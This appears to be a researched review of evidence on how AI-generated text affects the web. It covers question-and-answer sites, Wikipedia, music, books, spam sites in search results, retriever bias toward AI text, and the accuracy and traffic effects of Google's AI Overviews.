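On question-and-answer sites, the main worry is that people are writing less. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The fall was largest for the most widely used programming languages.

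*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions posted on a question-and-answer site between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The share of easier questions fell mainly in subjects that already had many questions on the site. Han and colleagues found no similar shift between subjects from 2019 to 2022, which makes AI a more likely cause.

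These figures are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced ones fell too.

A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot probably saves time, but other people lose out because the answer stays in a private chat where they can't find or correct it. This may matter little at first for basic questions on popular subjects, since the site already has plenty of answers to them, but it will matter more as software changes and those answers go out of date. AI developers could lose out too, because they have used the site's archive to train language models. Not every community has shrunk in this way, though. The title of *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) indicates that requests for information on that discussion site did not fall.

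*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that 4.4% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained significant AI text. Those articles had fewer references than new articles in general, which makes them harder for readers to check, and were less connected to the rest of the encyclopedia. AI may not be the cause of these weaknesses, since inexperienced editors may be more likely both to use AI and to write thin articles.

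For local news, the available figure measures how common AI text is rather than its quality. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% contained detectable AI text, mostly in small local outlets. An understaffed paper might use AI to turn a reporter's notes on a council meeting into an article, or to fill space with text that nobody checks. The effect on readers also depends on whether the paper would otherwise have covered the meeting.

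### Music, video and books

In music, AI-generated tracks make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to AI music would be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

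The share is low partly because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Deezer also announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months. People may hear more AI music on services that don't filter it. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

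Another Deezer figure makes exposure sound much higher because it counts anyone with even one AI track. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in the playlists they brought from other services. By contrast, 74% of streaming users surveyed by the polling company Ipsos thought they had none. If everyone has 500 tracks and the AI ones are spread at random, one AI track in every 600 is enough for 57% of people to have at least one.

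In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human one, so those AI songs can't have been obviously worse on a first hearing. But in the 2026 survey, 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming services.

People make similar complaints about low-effort AI video, but there is less data to test them. Dolezal and colleagues studied only text and say web-wide studies of other media are urgently needed.

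The evidence on quality is stronger for books, because readers rate them. New e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that average star ratings and sales ranks worsened over that period. They attribute the decline to the growing share of books containing AI text, which passed half of new releases in 2025. However, most of the difference in use between AI books and other books comes from differences between their authors. Many writers who use AI would presumably have had few readers anyway.

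Average quality can fall without making readers worse off. If 200 poor books join 100 good ones, the average falls but all the good books are still available. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books brought readers a modest net benefit. Readers would be worse off if the poor books made good ones harder to find or less worthwhile to write.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales. On average, they sold about half as many copies as novels with no AI text. But their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and they took a growing share of the top sales ranks.

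In seven of eight genres, novels without AI text released in 2025 earned less per book than those released in 2023. AI may not be the only reason, since a rise in human-written novels would also divide readers' money among more books. The sales also don't show that readers were happy with what they bought. None of the novels came with a statement about whether it contained AI text, so buyers had to judge from the cover, the description and a short preview.

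### Benefits for writers and readers

AI can also make writing better. Dolezal and colleagues note that it may help people who are writing in a second language, or who find writing hard, to take part in public discussion online. It can summarise complicated documents for people who would struggle with the originals, and translate material into languages that have little online content. The researchers cite other studies for these benefits and did not measure them.

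The benefit depends on what would have existed otherwise. If a plumber who speaks little English uses a chatbot to tidy up a page of prices and opening hours, customers get a clearer page with the same facts. Without AI, the page might have been confusing, or the plumber might never have written it. Dolezal and colleagues counted AI-generated and AI-assisted text together in the monthly AI share, so improvements from editing could have hidden harm from pages that AI wrote from scratch.

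Translation is similarly complicated because language models perform worse in languages with little training data, as Han and colleagues note, and speakers of those languages often have the most to gain. A flawed translation of medical advice could be much better than nothing for someone who can't read the original, but it could be dangerous if it gets a dose wrong.

### Measured and unmeasured quality

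Researchers have measured tone and similarity in meaning across large samples of the web, and they have measured ratings and sales of books. Wikipedia provides some evidence on sourcing. Researchers have checked facts on new websites, but on too few pages to tell whether AI text is less accurate.

None of these studies measured whether web pages were up to date, how many of their claims were impossible to check, whether readers found what they needed, or how long it took them. An experiment could test the last two by giving people the same question, randomly assigning them an AI-written or a human-written page, and comparing how many reach a correct answer and how quickly. The pages would have to be ones that people visit in everyday life.

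## Whether ordinary search results have filled with low-quality pages

A poor page wastes people's time only if they open it, and many people find pages through a search engine. The engine's ranking system decides which matching pages to show first, using signs of quality such as links from other sites. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means building pages to match those signs. It can help people find good pages, but it can also push bad ones up the results. Search companies change their ranking systems in response, and publishers adapt again. This cycle began long before ChatGPT. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes Google updates from 2011 and 2012 that targeted low-quality sites and bought links.

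### What cheap text changes

A page built to rank makes a profit if

$$\text{visits} \times \text{income per visit} > \text{cost of the page}$$

The income usually comes from advertisements or affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader follows them to a shop. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) notes that language models have driven the cost of producing another page towards zero. They don't reduce what a visit earns, however. If a visit earns one cent, an article that cost $50 needs 5,000 visits to break even, while one that cost five cents needs five. Publishers can then make money from articles on questions that very few people ask.

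The number of searches doesn't grow with the number of pages, so the extra pages compete for the same visits. Making more of them remains worthwhile until the average new page earns no more than the tiny amount it costs to make. As with scam emails, filters have to improve just to keep results as good as they were. Meanwhile, a reviewer who tests vacuum cleaners still has to obtain each one.

### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

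*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best record of search results from around the time of ChatGPT's release. The researchers studied product reviews, where readers want impartial advice but sites often earn commission on what they recommend. They ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results, and saved the top 20 results for each. They first did this in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and repeated it about every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023.

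Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages in Google's results and just over 40% of those in Bing's and DuckDuckGo's, compared with 2.35% in a large collection of popular web pages. Much of that gap is expected, because only about 7% of the collection's pages were reviews. A fairer comparison is with a simple keyword-based search engine run on that collection with the same queries. Affiliate links appeared on 18% of the pages it returned, though it was worse at finding reviews than the commercial engines.

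On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and longer, more repetitive text. The correlation between position and affiliate links was −0.99, but it is based on the average at each position, so it can't predict where any one page will rank. Bevendorff and colleagues also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. They classed 4 of the 45 in Google's results as outright spam and another 7 as "review farms", which produce low-effort product lists in bulk. They classed 14 of the 62 in Bing's results as spam.

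Google's ranking updates helped temporarily. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered.

Google's results seem to have contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, although the study's title makes it easy to cite as proof that Google got worse, or even that AI made it worse. Bing started out worse but improved more. The number of links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. One measure, the variety of words on a page, got worse on all three search engines. But it is only a rough guide to quality, because it also falls when pages get longer and common words recur.

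The study didn't isolate the effect of AI either. Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that some of the repetitive pages were AI-generated, but they didn't run a detector, and there was already plenty of spam in the first round. They also didn't check whether the recommended products were any good.

### Sites dominated by AI text

A later study looked for AI text directly. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, set out to find websites whose informational prose is mostly AI-written, with little human input. Judging whole sites allowed them to use Binoculars, the free detector described earlier, even though it makes many mistakes on single pages. Their method has four steps:

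1. Collect pages from a site and strip out menus, footers and other boilerplate.
2. Discard pages that are not in English, have fewer than 200 tokens, are not mostly prose, or largely repeat text from elsewhere on the site. A site needs 15 remaining pages to be classified.
3. Score each page with Binoculars, then summarise the 15 scores as nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.
4. Feed those nine numbers into a simple classifier, which labels the site as AI-dominated or not.

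They trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 real sites from 2014 and 1,172 altered sites, in which a language model had replaced the main text of every page. In at least nine out of ten test runs, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the AI-written ones. When it used one page per site instead of 15, those limits rose to 0.7% and 15.2%.

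As with single pages, false alarms matter most while AI text is rare. If 5% of sites were AI-dominated, about one in 44 flagged sites would be flagged by mistake. That would rise to one in six if the method wrongly flagged 1% of human-written sites.

He and Govindan first applied the method to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, dating each site by its earliest sampled page. The share of AI-dominated sites was 2.0% among those that first appeared in the second half of 2022, 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for January to July 2026. The 20.9% figure covers only recent sites. Across the full sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%.

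Between February and August 2025, they then searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions taken from the titles of random wikiHow articles. Of the 18,169 sites in the top 20 results that had enough text to classify, 13.6% were AI-dominated. At least one such site appeared in the top 20 for 63.5% of the questions, and in the top ten for 43.8%. The 2,470 AI-dominated sites appeared about six times each, or some 15,000 times among roughly 200,000 results, so they accounted for only about 1.5 results in every 20.

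Within the top 20, these sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. But the comparison leaves out sites that never reached the top 20. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports an analysis in which AI-generated articles did far worse in search than human-written ones. Both findings can be true if most AI articles never rank.

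The histories of these sites also fit the idea that AI has made text cheaper to produce. About two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results existed before 2023, and roughly a third of those had been idle or nearly empty. HackySackGame.com, for example, was an unused domain in 2013 and later offered injury advice. Among sites that had published steadily before ChatGPT, the AI-dominated ones typically added pages 2.3 times as fast afterward, while the others slowed down.

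In the combined Common Crawl and Bing samples, AI-dominated sites were less likely than others to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests that they rely on one-off visits. The largest group with a single owner had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author.

### Why the counts are too low, and what they leave out

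He and Govindan treat their figures as lower bounds, mainly because Binoculars misses text from the newest language models. When they made 67 sites with the website builder Wix in September 2026, their method didn't flag any of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. The paid detector Pangram caught all the new Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Newer models may also explain why the share among recent sites dipped after mid-2025.

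More than two-thirds of the sites in Bing's results had too little suitable text to classify. If any of those are AI-dominated, the share of questions affected would be higher. However, the false-alarm rate was measured on sites archived in 2014, and the detector will wrongly flag more human-written pages if newer ones resemble AI text more closely.

A site's appearance in the results also doesn't show that anyone clicked on it. People mostly look at the first few results, and a typical AI-dominated site sat around position 12. The searches used random wikiHow titles, which don't reflect how often people ask each question, and ran on Bing. *The enshittification of online search?* puts Bing's market share at 3%, against over 90% for Google. The study by He and Govindan didn't check whether the AI-dominated sites gave worse advice than the sites they displaced.

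### Do ranking models prefer AI text?

AI-written pages might also rank well because of how they are written. Many search systems use a dense retriever, a neural network that turns the query and each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and ranks passages by how well their vectors match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers tend to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Two papers from 2026 attribute this tendency to how the models are trained.

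Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human-written scientific passages with copies reworded by the language model Llama 2, then ran 300 queries. The retriever Contriever, trained without human judgments of relevance, put a correct human passage first for 83 queries and a correct AI copy first for 68. A version trained further on MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries and passages that people have marked as relevant, put a correct human passage first for 72 queries and a correct AI copy first for 93.

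Training did not move every model towards AI text. Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers on two datasets. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations favoured AI text, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before. The preference also depended on the training text. On a set of general questions, Contriever strongly preferred human passages after training on human-written ones, but preferred AI passages after training on AI rewrites of the same material. If search companies train their models on a web with more and more AI text, the preference could reinforce itself.

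Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments leaned towards AI text in all 70 combinations, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that passages marked as relevant differ from the rest in style as well as in content. They are more predictable and use slightly more specific words, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A model can therefore learn to use style as a shortcut, so that its score is roughly a sum of two parts:

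$$\text{score} \approx q \cdot d_{\text{meaning}} + q \cdot d_{\text{style}}$$

Here *q* is the query's vector, and the two *d* terms are the parts of the passage's vector that reflect its meaning and its style. To test the idea, Huang and colleagues took the average difference between the vectors of AI passages and their human counterparts, scaled it to length one (*n*), and removed that component from every passage vector *v*:

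$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

Across five datasets, this shrank the average preference for AI text by between a third and nine-tenths, depending on the retriever.

It is less clear which features of style matter. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using each retriever's own network and found that the more predictable version of a passage scored higher about half the time, as expected by chance. In Huang and colleagues' data, predictability and score were also very weakly correlated, with a magnitude of at most 0.033. Older ranking methods that match keywords do not consistently rank AI text above human text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

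None of these experiments used a commercial search engine, which would also take account of links and filter out spam. When an AI-written passage ranks above a human-written one with the same meaning, the reader loses little, but the human writer loses a visit.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what might happen as AI pages accumulate. For each of 1,000 queries, they took ten pages from Google's results and gradually added 20 AI-written articles, each combining material from some of those pages. By the end, AI articles made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. Yet when a language model answered the queries from those results, its accuracy stayed around 68–70%. An AI judge rated the AI articles correct more often than the original pages (67% against 52%), perhaps because each AI article drew on several sources.

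In a second test, the added articles contained deliberate errors. They made up 19% of the top ten results under keyword ranking, but almost none when a language model ranked the pages. So AI articles can crowd the results without making answers less accurate, at least while there are human-written pages to copy from. The simulation can't show what would happen if people stopped writing those pages because nobody visited them.

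### Google's rules and repeated audits

Google doesn't ban AI-written pages. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three new spam policies. One, on "scaled content abuse", covers mass-produced pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. Another covers expired domains whose new owners exploit the old reputation, as seems to have happened with some of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results. Google tells site owners that generative AI can be useful for research and for structuring original content, but using it to make many pages "without adding value for users" may break the rules. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI responses in search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes this as an application of existing rules.

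To see whether such rules work, researchers need to run the same queries repeatedly over several years. *The enshittification of online search?* says there are no robust, affordable methods for doing this. It uses a single snapshot of 1,467 programming queries from October 2023 and judges quality by how high Stack Overflow ranks. Stack Overflow's average position was 1.9 on Bing and 2.8 on Google. This measure will become less reliable as fewer people post on Stack Overflow and its answers age.

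*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the largest repeated audit. It covered 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, with searches in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages returned for a query in one round were still there in the next, and Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study. Yet the average quality score of the sites barely changed, rising from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale where 1 is best.

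This is evidence against a sharp decline in that period, but the scores rate whole sites, so they wouldn't fall if a respected magazine began publishing careless AI-written reviews. Queries shared on social media also include many about politics and conspiracy theories, so they may not represent everyday searches, such as how to fix a tap. The series ends in September 2024, before the growth of AI text on the web sped up, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one since.

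## AI answers in search: accuracy, sources and lost visits

Google now answers many searches itself, so people can get a wrong answer without opening any of the results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites company figures showing that more than 2 billion people see its AI Overviews. An overview may be more or less accurate than what people would have read without it, and it may take visitors away from the sites it summarises.

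### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google produces an overview in four steps:

1. Its systems decide whether to show one. Google says they do so when a summary would add to the ordinary results and they have high confidence in its quality, but it doesn't publish the criteria.
2. The search system retrieves pages relevant to the query.
3. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes a summary based on those pages.
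4. The summary appears with links to its sources, typically about eight. Only the first three are visible until the user clicks for more.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model that works from retrieved pages should make up less than one that relies on what it learned in training. Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article. Google says overviews are more accurate than that because they draw on search results.

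Estimates of how often overviews appear depend mostly on the searches tested. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* tested 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found an overview for 13.7% of them. About half of the queries were about sport, and few were questions. Among queries phrased as questions, the figure was 64.7%. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of 5,000 queries taken from real users. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where people searched for whatever they liked, the figure was 42%.

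The same question can also produce different overviews. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, on average 66% of the sources cited in either overview appeared in both. The overlap for ordinary search results was 78%.

### Correct answers and supported answers

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and supported if the pages it cites back it up. It can be one without the other. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua took place, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. Its AI overview named Paul, and one of its sources, a satirical Facebook post, supported that answer. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him.

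The best-known accuracy test comes from Oumi, an AI start-up, which ran 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

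The share of answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Readers got the right answer more often but could confirm it from the links less often.

Google said the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the questions are unusually hard, because at least one AI model had answered each of them wrongly. Overviews may therefore do better on everyday questions. Oumi also marked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. These objections cast more doubt on the 91% figure than on the improvement from 85%, because both rounds used the same benchmark.

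*Measuring Google AI Overviews* tested whether cited pages supported the overviews' claims, using searches that were popular at the time. The researchers had a language model split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| They support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
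| They don't mention it | 7.0% |
| They contradict it | 2.7% |
| They disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%. The researchers couldn't read cited posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those posts supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers collected the pages.

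The 11.0% figure isn't directly comparable with Oumi's 56%, because it counts individual claims and Oumi judged whole answers. The average overview makes about 13 claims. When whole overviews are counted, 58% of those in the larger study contained at least one unsupported claim. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the researchers checked claims only against the cited pages.

Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, but a supported answer can still leave out something important. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* cites an audit by Hu and colleagues of searches about baby care and pregnancy. Overviews appeared for 84% of those searches, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

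### Which pages the overviews cite

Sites cited in AI Overviews are more credible on average than those on the first page of results as a whole, but no more credible than the top links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine expert and public ratings. Cited sites averaged 0.732 and first-page sites 0.611, partly because social media and similar platforms supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

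However, people mostly click results near the top. The first result had an average score of 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the sites cited in the overview above it. The top three results also scored slightly higher than the cited sites, which scored higher only when compared with the top ten. The comparison leaves out about 40% of the cited links and half of the first-page links because they had no score.

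Grossman and colleagues also found that overviews cite well-known sites less often than ordinary results do. The top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in the overview. Overviews were also less likely to cite government and educational sites. Relying on obscure pages makes overviews easier to manipulate, although a small site can be an excellent source. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named Germain first among tech journalists known for competitive eating, The Star reports. Google replied that most such examples involve searches that people wouldn't really make.

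Some of the pages that AI search tools cite are AI-written. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the detector Pangram on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, and it flagged about 16% as AI-written. The flagged share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

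The true share may be higher. Pangram missed 31% of a test set of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages in the audit and didn't wrongly flag any human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-written (0.16 / 0.69). Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test AI Overviews, and their result for Gemini may not apply to it. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 11% of the sources cited by Gemini or AI Overviews were cited by both, although both are Google products. Allaham and Diakopoulos also didn't check whether the AI-written pages were less accurate than the others.

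### Wrong answers per hour

News reports turned Oumi's error rate into a much more alarming number. TechSpot wrote that Google users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, so that figure assumes an overview on every search and an error rate of 10%. A better estimate allows for searches without an overview:

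$$571 \text{ million} \times 0.42 \times 0.09 \approx 22 \text{ million}$$

Any estimate of the number of wrong answers depends heavily on how often overviews appear. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed they appear on half of searches and estimated 616 million wrong answers a day.

| Basis | Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 57 million |
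| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| Rate in the experiment by Agarwal and Sen | 42% | 9% | 22 million |
| Rate for trending queries | 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

All four estimates assume that overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on test questions. The error rate on real searches may be lower, because everyday questions are easier. But an overview that makes a dozen claims has more chances to contain an error than a one-line answer to a quiz question. Many errors will be in overviews that nobody reads, or in details that don't matter to the reader.

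### What people would otherwise have read

Whether these errors amount to degradation depends on what people would have read instead, which Oumi's test doesn't address, as The Decoder points out.

If AI overviews appear on 42% of searches, Google shows about 240 million an hour. Suppose 91% of them are right. Overviews then add 9.6 million wrong answers an hour if people would otherwise have found the right answer 95% of the time, but prevent 14.4 million if people would have found it only 85% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured how often people would find the right answer without overviews.

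When Agarwal and Sen hid overviews, 54 of every 100 affected searches still ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 72 when overviews appeared. If overviews never prompt a click that wouldn't have happened anyway, the 100 searches divide into three groups:

- In 28, people open a page with or without the overview.
- In 18, they open a page only if there is no overview.
- In 54, they don't open a page either way.

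In those 54 searches, people without an overview would have read the short extracts under the links, searched again or given up. Comparing overviews with full web pages would therefore make overviews look worse than they are for more than half of the searches. A fair test would give people the same questions with and without overviews and check the answers they reached.

### The experiment that hid overviews

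Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their desktop browser. One of the two main groups saw Google's overviews. The researchers' browser extension hid them from the other group, and the ordinary results moved up to fill the space. The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Over 95% of people in the two main groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

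| Average per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites, where an overview would appear | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click, where an overview would appear | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements, where an overview would appear | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clicks to outside sites on other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Where overviews appeared, clicks fell by 38% and searches without a click rose by a third (34.5% in the revised paper). Across all searches, with or without an overview, clicks to outside sites fell by about 16%. The number of searches per person didn't change significantly, so extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks.

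The last row of the table is a useful check because it covers searches where the extension changed nothing, and the two groups behaved almost identically on them. When the researchers later swapped people's assignments, clicks fell among people who began to see overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*.

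The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews in that position roughly halved clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. The losses were concentrated in searches for information. PPC Land reports that the revised paper found no measurable change when people were looking for a particular website or trying to buy something, although there were fewer of those searches.

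Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which people open a page and quickly leave. The experiment found no sign of this. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds in both groups, and about 4 in 10 clicks led back to the results page. More than a third of the clicks in the group without overviews would not have happened with them, so if most of those had been bounce clicks, that group should have had a higher share of quick exits.

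The two groups were equally satisfied and gave almost identical ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. But the survey was too small to detect slight differences. It also asked about Google in general, and most searches didn't trigger an overview, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit on the ones that did. People who were just as satisfied after fewer clicks may have saved time, but some may have been satisfied with a wrong answer.

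The survey could pick up large effects. People in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on the five-point scale, even though many of the unhappiest had probably dropped out. But they had to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. They also clicked through to outside sites less often, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. Dropouts make this comparison less reliable than the one between the two main groups.

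### Evidence from Pew and Wikipedia

The Pew Research Center's study of browsing data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, is consistent with this. It followed 900 US adults in March 2025, when about 18% of their searches produced an AI overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to those pages, compared with 16% for pages without an overview. Presumably some of them had found their answer and others had given up.

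Pew found far fewer clicks than Agarwal and Sen did, with or without overviews, probably because it collected the results pages in April and counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched one of the links. It would have missed clicks on results that had disappeared by then. The difference in clicks between pages with and without overviews remained after Pew allowed for query length and wording, but other differences between the searches could explain part of it.

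The size of Wikipedia's loss is much less certain. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* compares 52,262 English articles with their counterparts in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after Google began testing overviews in the US in March 2024. Its main estimate is a 15% fall in English page views, but two other statistical models give 8.1% and 3.5%.

The 15% and 3.5% estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about how many views English articles would have lost without overviews. English articles fell from an average of 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242 views or 16.6%. Articles in the other languages fell from about 153 views to 133, a loss of roughly 21 views or 13.5%. The main model is based on the assumption that each English article would otherwise have lost the same *number* of views as the others. Overviews then account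 for about 221 of the 242 lost views, or 15% of the original traffic. If English articles would instead have lost the same *percentage*, most of their decline would have happened anyway, and overviews would account for a loss of only about 3.5%.

For these articles, the 15% estimate amounts to about 350 million page views a month, and the 3.5% estimate to about 80 million. The paper's reasons for its main model are that publishers earn money from the number of views and that percentages can give too much weight to rarely read pages. But neither reason shows that a popular English article and a little-read Hindi one would have lost the same number of readers. The percentage assumption seems more natural when one group starts with almost ten times as many views.

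In the main model, the loss was also larger for articles on culture (19.6%) than for those on science and technology (7.4%), perhaps because a short summary is more likely to fully answer a question about a celebrity than one about chemistry.

### From lost visits to poorer answers

Overviews could eventually damage the material they depend on. Sites that lose visitors earn less, so they may publish less or check their work less carefully, which would leave Google with poorer pages to summarise. There is strong evidence that sites are losing visits, but the evidence is weaker for each later step.

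Many of these sites lose advertising revenue when they lose visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cited. Links inside overviews replace few of the lost visits, since they produced only about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

In the revised results, overviews appeared on 53% of searches for information. If they cut clicks by 40% where they appear, a rough calculation suggests that a site that explains things would lose about 21% of its visits from search. If half of its visitors come from search, that is about 11% of its total traffic. If its income fell by the same proportion, a site with a 10% profit margin would start to lose money.

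Publishers' own figures show a decline but don't establish its cause. Digiday reports that visits from Google search to 19 of the roughly 40 members of Digital Content Next, a trade group that includes The New York Times and Condé Nast, fell by a median of 10% from a year earlier over eight weeks in mid-2025. The travel blog The Planet D lost 90% of its traffic after overviews arrived, and then closed. Changes in Google's ranking or people switching to chatbots could have contributed to both declines. Google disputes such accounts, and Reid has written that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic".

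Little direct evidence shows whether sites produce worse material after losing visitors. A study could follow sites for several years and compare those whose subjects often trigger overviews with those whose subjects rarely do. Sites without advertising could also suffer. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites earlier research finding that the size of Wikipedia's audience affects how willing volunteers are to contribute.

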